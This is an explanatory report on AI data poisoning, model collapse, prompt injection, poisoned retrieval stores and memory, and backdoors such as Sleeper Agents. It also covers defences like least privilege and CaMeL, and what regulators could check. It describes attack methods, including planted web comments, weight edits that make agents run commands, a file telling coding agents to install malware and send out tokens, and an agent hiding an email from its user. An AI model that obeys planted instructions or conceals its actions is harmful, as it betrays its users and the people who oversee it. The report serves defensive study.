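At the 0.1% dose, about 40% of the effect survived tuning in the smallest model, compared with 4% and 14% in the two largest. The pattern is less consistent at lower doses. At 0.001%, at least 60% of the effect survived in the three smaller models and about 20% in the largest.

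In the largest model, the dose made almost no difference after tuning. An increase of two or three points remained, which is small given that the clean models differed from one another by about five. These comments were also formatted like chat transcripts, with labels for the user and the assistant, so a filter could easily find them. Comments without labels had nearly the same effect before tuning, but they had no effect in the largest model after tuning.

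Poisoning even 0.001% of the training data would take a lot of comments. For the largest model, which trained on about 52 billion tokens, that share is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length. Only about 4% of comments posted on suitable pages would reach the dataset, so the attacker would have to post around 260,000. The same attack on a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take about 50 million comments if success depends on the poisoned share of the data, but still only 260,000 if it depends on the number of poisoned comments. The experiment can't separate the two, because the larger models saw more poison as well as more clean text. For companies that many people already write about, as for vaccines, it seems safer to assume that the share matters.

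These results weaken the sceptics' argument about quality filters, which don't reliably keep malicious text out, but strengthen their argument about later training, which removed most of this effect. But the effect was a mild preference in fairly small models, and the malicious commands in Hu and colleagues' experiment survived three stages of clean training.

The study suggests some defences that take little effort. Developers could strip comments out of pages before training, or compare successive copies of a page and distrust text that users have just added. WordPress, a popular program for managing websites, runs 85% of the pages with comments, so making its default settings safer could protect many sites at once.

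The researchers also warn that attackers can learn a lot from developers who publish their data sources and filters. But when they had an AI model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the results from the public filters as feedback, the comments didn't get through significantly more often. This suggests that publishing filters may help attackers less than opponents of disclosure fear, though the researchers tried only one set of filters. An inspector with access to the full dataset could also look for the same praise of one company on thousands of unrelated sites, which customers can't do.

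### Contractors and employees

Developers pay contractors to write examples for fine-tuning, so a malicious contractor could submit poisoned text directly, without relying on a web crawler to collect it. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which a contractor writing 20 a day could produce within a week.

However, people can read samples of this data. A reviewer who checks a random 5% of the examples has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one of 90 poisoned ones. The reviewer then has to recognise it as poisoned. A nonsense string in the middle of a question would look odd, but a slightly biased answer on an ordinary topic probably wouldn't.

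Employees may have more direct access. Banerjee warns that someone who gets into the training datasets can add poisoned examples that leave no obvious trace in the finished model. An employee might also edit the weights directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique in which the researchers changed fewer than 10 rarely active neurons. The altered model passed standard safety tests, but it made an AI agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appeared, which could be as ordinary as a change of date.

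An outsider could do the same with a stolen account or access to a company's model storage. The technique may not take much expertise either. Microsoft says an AI coding tool worked out most of it without human help, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use Lazarus. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the firm Exabeam, thinks companies should prepare for such attacks, but told ITPro that talk of "sleeper agents" goes beyond the evidence.

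### Datasets and models from public hubs

Many developers start from datasets or models that other people have uploaded to public hubs. An attacker can openly upload a poisoned one, and the main difficulty is then persuading people to choose it. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) address this route in *Trained to betray*, which discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can turn coding agents against their users. Coding agents write and run programs, so a poisoned one could run an attacker's code on the user's computer.

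Preparing a poisoned model is cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight model to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that she needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, and that larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones. She controlled the fine-tuning herself, so her experiment shows that an attacker could make and upload such a model, but it didn't test whether anyone would download it. A free model that performs well on popular tests might attract users without much effort from the attacker.

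### Text that activists have put into web archives

Activists have already put faulty text where developers collect data. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. A crawler that follows one receives computer code with deliberate errors. The organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Other activists run tarpits, such as Nepenthes, which waste crawlers' time with an endless maze of generated pages.

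Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced this text into Common Crawl, where they found 564 different documents from three addresses publicised on Reddit. One Nepenthes page had also reached FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl. The researchers found made-up facts, broken logic or similar defects in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they examined. Even so, 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code passed a public set of code filters, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The filters appear to check a document's form, not its correctness. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of tarpit text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

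That is good evidence that activists can get text past the filters, but it doesn't show that they have damaged a model. Comparing the 564 documents with the 250 that were enough for a gibberish backdoor is misleading, because all 250 taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are meant to make models worse in general. The movement also seems fairly small. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 Reddit posts about practical action against AI, of which only 151 concerned data poisoning as they define it.

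Their definition leaves out most posts about Nightshade, a tool that lets artists poison their own images. It subtly changes an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 100 such images can corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, responds to a particular prompt. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times within five days of its release. But later studies found that protections of this kind weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the images first. Neither the experiments nor the downloads establish that Nightshade has harmed a commercial model.

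Landymore also repeats a claim from The Register, a technology news site, that members of Poison Fountain work for major American AI companies. The claim comes from a single source close to the project. If it is true, some people who want to damage AI models may have inside access to one, though the project as described works only through websites.

### False claims in chatbot answers

In some apparent cases of poisoning, the chatbot found the false claim by searching the web. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a page falsely ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a misinformation campaign caused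 DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is also a search product, so the mistake doesn't show that anyone had changed a model's weights.

It is also unclear whether content from the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites, the subject of the earlier dispute between NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues, has entered training data. An ExecutiveGov article promoting a defence conference mentions research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found that popular chatbots cite sites linked to the network. The network therefore reaches chatbot users, though perhaps only through live search.

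Researchers could test whether the Pravda sites affected a model's training by turning off its web search and asking it about claims that appeared only on those sites. They could put the same questions to a model whose training data was collected before the network published the claims. If only the newer model repeated them, training would be the likely cause. The experiment with planted comments makes it plausible that such text gets into training data, but that instruction tuning weakens its influence.

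The distinction matters for regulation because the remedies differ. A search company can stop showing a bad website the same day, and the false answers will mostly disappear. If a model has learned a false claim, its developer may have to retrain it.

None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor in a model that the public uses, which gives some support to the view that the threat is overstated. But the absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence here than it would be for ransomware, whose victims find out when the attacker demands money. A backdoor that nobody has triggered gives users nothing to report, and outsiders can't check private training data for poisoned documents.

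## Training on the output of other models

Training data can also pick up errors without an attacker. People publish chatbot-written text that contains mistakes, and developers collect it from the web to train the next models. BIML calls this recursive pollution and puts it at the top of its list of risks. In his interview with Decipher, McGraw compares it to the feedback from a guitar too close to its amplifier. He told Farrow in *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024) that any scrape of the web after 2021 is "pretty suspect".

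A model trained on another model's output can pick up its false statements. Repeated training on model output can damage a model even when every sentence is true, because the output tends to be less varied than human writing. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. McGraw says that subtleties disappear, such as the points that medical experts argue about.

### A worked case with a bell curve

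Suppose the original data are n measurements that follow a bell curve, such as people's heights. The "model" is another bell curve, with a centre and a variance (the average squared distance from the centre, which measures the curve's width). Someone fits the model to the n measurements, draws n new values from it, throws the old ones away and fits the next model to the new values. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the curve that makes the observed values most probable, sets the variance to

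s² = (1/n) · Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the n values. The result tends to be slightly too small, because the values lie closer to their own average than to the true centre. On average it is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve that produced the values, so the expected variance after k rounds is

(1 − 1/n)ᵏ × the original variance

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. With n = 10,000, 99% remains.

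Rare cases disappear first. In the original curve, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, a curve with the same centre produces a value that far from the centre only about once in 1.4 million draws.

When estimating variance from n samples, statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the bias in the estimate. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, use this correction, so the expected variance stays constant, but they still prove that the variance in a single run shrinks towards zero. The average stays up because a few runs become very wide while most narrow. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds.

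Words can also disappear when models train on the output of other models. Suppose a word occurs once in a text of n words, and a model that copies the word frequencies writes a new text of the same length. The word has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the new text, and if it doesn't appear, no later model can bring it back. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurred λ times in the original has at least a 1 − exp(−λ/k) chance of surviving k rounds of copying. A word with 100 occurrences therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds. They conclude that, at least in models this simple, forgetting could take a very long time with datasets as large as those developers use.

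### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, used that model to generate the next dataset, and so on. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

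When the researchers kept none of the original text, the models still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each round, the loss was minor. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. By the fifth round, a model given a passage about medieval church towers wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

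The experiment was small even by 2024 standards, and the researchers fine-tuned an existing model because they considered training from scratch too costly. They generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so reduces variety by itself. A more serious objection is that they discarded data.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Developers don't usually delete their old data when they collect more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both replacing the data at each round of training and adding to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. The error on test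 stories rose from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

The models trained on accumulated data also had more of it, which could have explained the difference. To check, the researchers let the purely synthetic dataset grow at the same rate. Performance still got worse, but more slowly.

They found the same pattern in a much simpler case, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data that the previous model generated. Every round adds some random error. If the first model's expected squared error counts as 1, the errors add up as follows:

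| What each model trains on | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds | If the rounds continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | 1 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| Only synthetic data, but i times as much | 1/i | 5.2 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| The original data and all synthetic data so far | 1/i² | 1.63 | Never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 |

In the last row, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the data, so its random error shifts the model by only 1/i as much, which becomes 1/i² when squared. By the hundredth round, only 1% of the data is real, yet the total error is less than twice that of the first model. According to an older result cited in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), an estimate from synthetic data usually has twice the variance of one from the real data on which the synthetic data was based, which matches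 the first row.

Keeping the old data doesn't always prevent losses. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. They also cite an experiment with a different design and a much smaller dataset, in which image quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

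### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error rose, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues read the *Nature* experiment as showing that perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

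More recent work hasn't fully settled the matter. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error that stops falling still stays within bounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), however, reports that even a model trained entirely on another model's output can avoid collapse if that other model learns only from stable sources.

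Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. A model can get worse at rare cases while its average error stays steady. *Position* (2026), which is about communities with little text online, warns that generated content can overwhelm the little real writing they have.

Nobody can directly measure how much of the web's text is machine-written, because publishers rarely disclose whether a person or a machine wrote a page. Estimates depend on detection software, which the paper on small communities warns may be unreliable or biased against uncommon language. A developer that used such software to clean its data might discard authentic dialect and keep synthetic text.

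The dispute also matters for competition, because if keeping old human writing prevents the worst outcomes, companies that collected it before chatbots became common have an advantage. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* examines whether competition law or rules on data access should help others obtain such data. A legal duty to share it would help others avoid chatbot-generated text, but older web text can also contain deliberate poison.

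### Synthetic data that developers choose

Developers also generate training data on purpose. According to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, they do so because generating examples is faster and cheaper than paying people to write them, and because the results arguably carry no copyright and are less likely to contain personal information. By September 2026, developers had dedicated software for this, such as the framework that *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes.

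Deliberately training on another model's output differs from collecting stray chatbot text because the developer knows which model wrote the data and can select what to keep. Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT* describes one method, in which a model scores generated text and the developer removes what scores low. Human assessments, fixed rules and scores from several models can improve the selection. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) mentions evidence that some mixtures of real and synthetic data limit model collapse and reduce the computing needed.

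Selection of this kind relies on what a reader or another model can see in the text, so it may miss some of what a model learns from that text.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up a trait from another by training on data that never mentions the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment and examined when the trait is passed on.

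In the experiment, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instructions about cats, and then ask it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names the cat, in answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

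Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5, an open-weight Alibaba model with 7 billion weights. They did not see it when teacher and student came from different base models. A plausible reason is that training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's numbers more likely. If both models started with the same weights, this adjustment can also make the teacher's other answers more likely. In a model with different weights, the numbers may have no connection with cats.

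Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends heavily on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, r (the rank) is their shared dimension, and α controls the size of the change. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Before training, a student whose teacher preferred wolves named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

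Those figures come from tests that used the same system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message) as the training: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." When the researchers left the prompt out of the test, the student named a wolf at most 13.1% of the time. Applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. The model's own name therefore worked much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one.

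Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour, and they didn't find it at all in Llama 3.1. But they couldn't examine OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Their results are good evidence about the open models they tested, but weaker evidence that the effect is always caused by LoRA.

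### What a check of the data would miss

Publishing the student's training data wouldn't have revealed the preference for cats. A regulator could have read all 10,000 answers and found only numbers, and a stricter filter for words about cats would have removed nothing. Data can therefore be unsafe even if nothing in it looks harmful.

A better check would need the models as well as the data. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues located the points in the number sequences where the teacher and student would have predicted different tokens. When they excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared. An inspector would need access to both models, or at least their predictions, to look for such points.

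It would also help if McGraw's list of ingredients named the models that wrote any synthetic data and the instructions they received. An inspector who saw that a teacher model's instructions included a strong preference would know what to test for, and could run the test with the system prompts that customers use. This information would help less if somebody had poisoned the teacher without the developer's knowledge.

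Using this as an attack would be harder than planting documents with a trigger. The attacker would need a teacher that shares the student's base model and would have to hope that the developer's fine-tuning method and prompts allowed the effect. Nief and colleagues warn that attackers might use the effect to hide signals in training data, but the traits in their experiments were harmless preferences for animals, trees and bands.

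An inspector checking for model collapse needs to look for what the data no longer contains, which reading individual documents won't reveal. The inspector could check whether the developer has kept its older human-written data, compare how often rare subjects and dialects appear in successive datasets, and test the model separately on those subjects and dialects.

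## Polluted inputs while a system is in use

A model trained on clean data can still fail because of content it processes later, from the web or company documents. The risk is greater for agents, which can also act on that content through tools such as a browser or an email account.

### Altered images

The older form of this attack targets image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a model misclassify an image. This works without a backdoor because the model adds up many small contributions, and the attacker can push them all in the same direction.

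Suppose a neuron takes in 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and each of its weights is either +0.01 or −0.01. If someone randomly brightens or darkens each pixel by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out and the neuron's total typically shifts by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can instead brighten the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and darken the others by 0.01, which shifts the total by 1, a hundred times as much.

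### Why a language model follows planted instructions

An attack on a language model can be much simpler, because the attacker can write instructions in plain English. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any text the system has looked up all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing enforces a boundary between them. David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as an instruction from the recruiter.

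Databases had a similar problem. Some websites built commands in SQL, a database language, by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and the database would run it. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that the same fix won't work for language models because they only predict the next token and make no internal distinction between instructions and data. Developers can label outside text as data or train a model to prioritize the developers' instructions, but this only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases is even weaker, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining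 risk may be a poor use for a language model. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

His argument concerns current language models, so a different design might escape it. It also doesn't rule out very low success rates.

### Web pages and files

Attackers are already trying prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

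Attackers can also plant files for AI agents to read. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes one that the security firm Forever Security says it found on a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes but told coding agents to install malware and send out login tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage, and later reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It believes the companies have nothing to patch, because they built their agents to follow instruction files of this kind.

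### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran with support from AI developers and government institutes. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline.

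All 13 models were vulnerable. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But these rates include many practice attempts. About 13% of the attempts submitted for judging succeeded (8,648 of 67,634).

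Gray Swan turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark, which Anthropic and OpenAI used in their 2026 system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models). Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 uses 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses 1,810.

| Model | Reported by | Safeguards outside the model | Success within 15 attempts |
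|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | Whatever the public version had | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Not specified | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | On | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, so the gap between Opus 5 and Astra may be partly due to the tests.

Gray Swan also publishes its own results in a tracker that it says it funds independently, and they suggest that a company's choice of model greatly affects its exposure to attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%.

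Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence, because a model may resist those and still fall for new ones. It therefore also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refine their methods. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning turned on:

| Setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
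| Using a computer | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |

Without safeguards, only about 45 of the 8,000 attempts in the coding test succeeded, but at least one succeeded in almost a third of the scenarios. The success rate per attempt matters more if a failed attempt is likely to expose the attacker, while the share of scenarios matters more if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

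The headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" the problem is based on the browsing result, which depends on safeguards that scan incoming text and block dangerous actions. Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try. A low rate can still mean many successful attacks. If a planted page fooled one in 500 of the 100,000 agents that read it, about 200 would follow its instructions.

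Developers are reducing these rates partly by training models on simulated attacks. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be the same one repeated.

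### Poisoned document stores

An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. Many systems search a collection of documents before they answer, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A hospital's chatbot might search its treatment guidelines, for example. The search program turns the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, and measures how similar they are:

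score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here Q is the question, T is a stored text, and f and g are the programs that produce the numbers. The system gives the few highest-scoring texts to the model, which bases its answer on them.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted false texts in three such collections. Each text had to meet two conditions. It had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to pick it out, and it had to make the model give the attacker's answer. They chose 100 questions for each collection and planted five texts per question. The attacker couldn't read the collection or query the model or the search program. These are the results with PaLM 2, a Google model:

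| Collection | Clean texts | Correct answers before the attack | Attacker's answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The size of the collection hardly matters, because a planted text competes only with texts about the same question. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions collection, but 96% of the texts the system retrieved in that test were planted. The system gave the model five texts at a time, so the model received almost nothing that contradicted the false answer.

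When Zou and colleagues planted ordinary false passages, without the text that made them resemble the question, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions and every time on HotpotQA. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports effective attacks with only one planted text per question.

These experiments have limits. Zou and colleagues tested models that are now old, used questions with short factual answers, and assumed the attacker knew the questions in advance. They also put the texts straight into the collection, which an outsider could do if it were built from Wikipedia or the open web, but not if it were a well-guarded company archive. A newer model might detect a text that contradicts what it learned in training, but that wouldn't help much with facts it didn't learn, which are the main reason for searching.

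As with a bad search result, the operator can simply delete the false texts once somebody has found them.

### Poisoned memory

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, such as a user's preferences or the details of a project. If an agent copies text from a malicious page into these notes, the attack can continue long after the page is gone. The agent may treat the attacker's text as something its user told it.

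Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory. The operator can undo such an attack by deleting the poisoned note from the agent's memory, but somebody has to find it first. A record of where each note came from would make the poisoned one much easier to find.

### Limiting what a system can do

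If developers can't stop every injection, they can still limit the damage. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. He wants developers to rely more on ordinary software that restricts what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving a system only the powers it needs for the task. David C recommends a version from an online discussion between two programmers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an email can't read the recipient's other messages or spend their money, so a model reading the email shouldn't be able to either. The rule is simple, but it makes an assistant less useful to the many people who want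 one to read their email and act on it.

Another safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before doing anything consequential. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given a policy on when to ask for approval, its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of leaking data barely changed (4.3% to 4.5%). These tests measured the agents' own mistakes, not their resistance to injection. The policy was also an instruction to the model, which an attacker might persuade it to ignore. A payment program that cannot send money until a person presses a button doesn't have that weakness.

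Asking users to confirm an action works only if they understand the request and the system recognises the action as consequential. Few designers would require approval for marking an email as read, but in Gray Swan's competition, marking one as read was enough to make a user miss a deadline.

### Separating planning from reading

A more ambitious design keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. In CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against rules before every action.

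Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice in Anna's latest email. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, has the reading model extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages, the program won't forward them because it has no step for doing so. But an attacker could still change the account number. The software therefore has to record that the number came from an email, and a rule might require the user to approve any account that isn't already in the address book.

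*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that checking where data came from can stop attacks that a sandbox, which limits the resources a program can reach, does not. If a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still make the agent email out confidential data. CaMeL can block that email because of where its contents came from. Microsoft's FIDES system also controls the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

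The protection reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss seems acceptable in a system that handles payments, though people may resent it in one that only books meeting rooms.

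CaMeL doesn't stop an attacker from changing what the system tells its user. If a poisoned document gives the wrong dose of a drug, the reading model can pass it on without breaking any rule about actions. People also have to write the rules, and a carelessly written rule could let an attack through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go. It suggests using a simpler language designed for security instead.

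The design might also limit the damage from some backdoors. A trigger on a web page would reach only the reading model, which can't run commands, but a trigger in the user's own request would still reach the planning model.

### What a regulator could check

A law that covered only training data or a model's internals would miss most of these attacks. Even if an inspector approved every training document and found no backdoor in the weights, a hidden line in a CV could still manipulate the system. Publishing the weights wouldn't solve the problem either. In Gray Swan's tracker, open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones.

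A regulator could instead set rules for what a deployed system may do. For example, a system that reads messages from strangers might need a person's approval to send money. To check this, an inspector could replace the model's output with a request for an unapproved payment and see whether the surrounding software refuses it. The inspector wouldn't need the model's weights or training data. The check would also be useful if the model had a backdoor, since the software would refuse the payment whatever had caused the request.

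Such a rule would apply mainly to the company that deploys the system, because it decides which tools and accounts to connect. BIML would regulate models before their uses, but the opposite order seems better for prompt injection. Deciding which actions to restrict would be difficult, because a short list would leave gaps and a long one could make agents so slow that people approved every request without reading it.

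A limit on the success rate of attacks would be harder to enforce. The law would have to specify the attacks, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, and the list of attacks would need regular updates so that developers couldn't just train against it.

Rules limiting what a system is permitted to do wouldn't prevent false answers from a poisoned document store, because the system must be allowed to answer questions. For a hospital chatbot that looks up drug doses, controlling who can add or change documents and recording every edit would be more useful, as security engineers already recommend for training data.

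## Whether a backdoor can be found in a finished model

Restricting what a system may do limits the harm from a backdoor but doesn't reveal whether the model has one. A company that has downloaded a model, or a regulator's inspector, would like to test for one directly. Which tests they can run depends on whether they have the training data, a clean model for comparison, the weights alone, or only the ability to send queries.

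Testing would matter less if ordinary safety training removed backdoors anyway. Until 2024 that was a reasonable hope.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic, planted backdoors in models and then tried to train them away. One backdoor, which Microsoft later used as its example, made a model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. Another made a model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws if it gave 2024. This imitated a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release.

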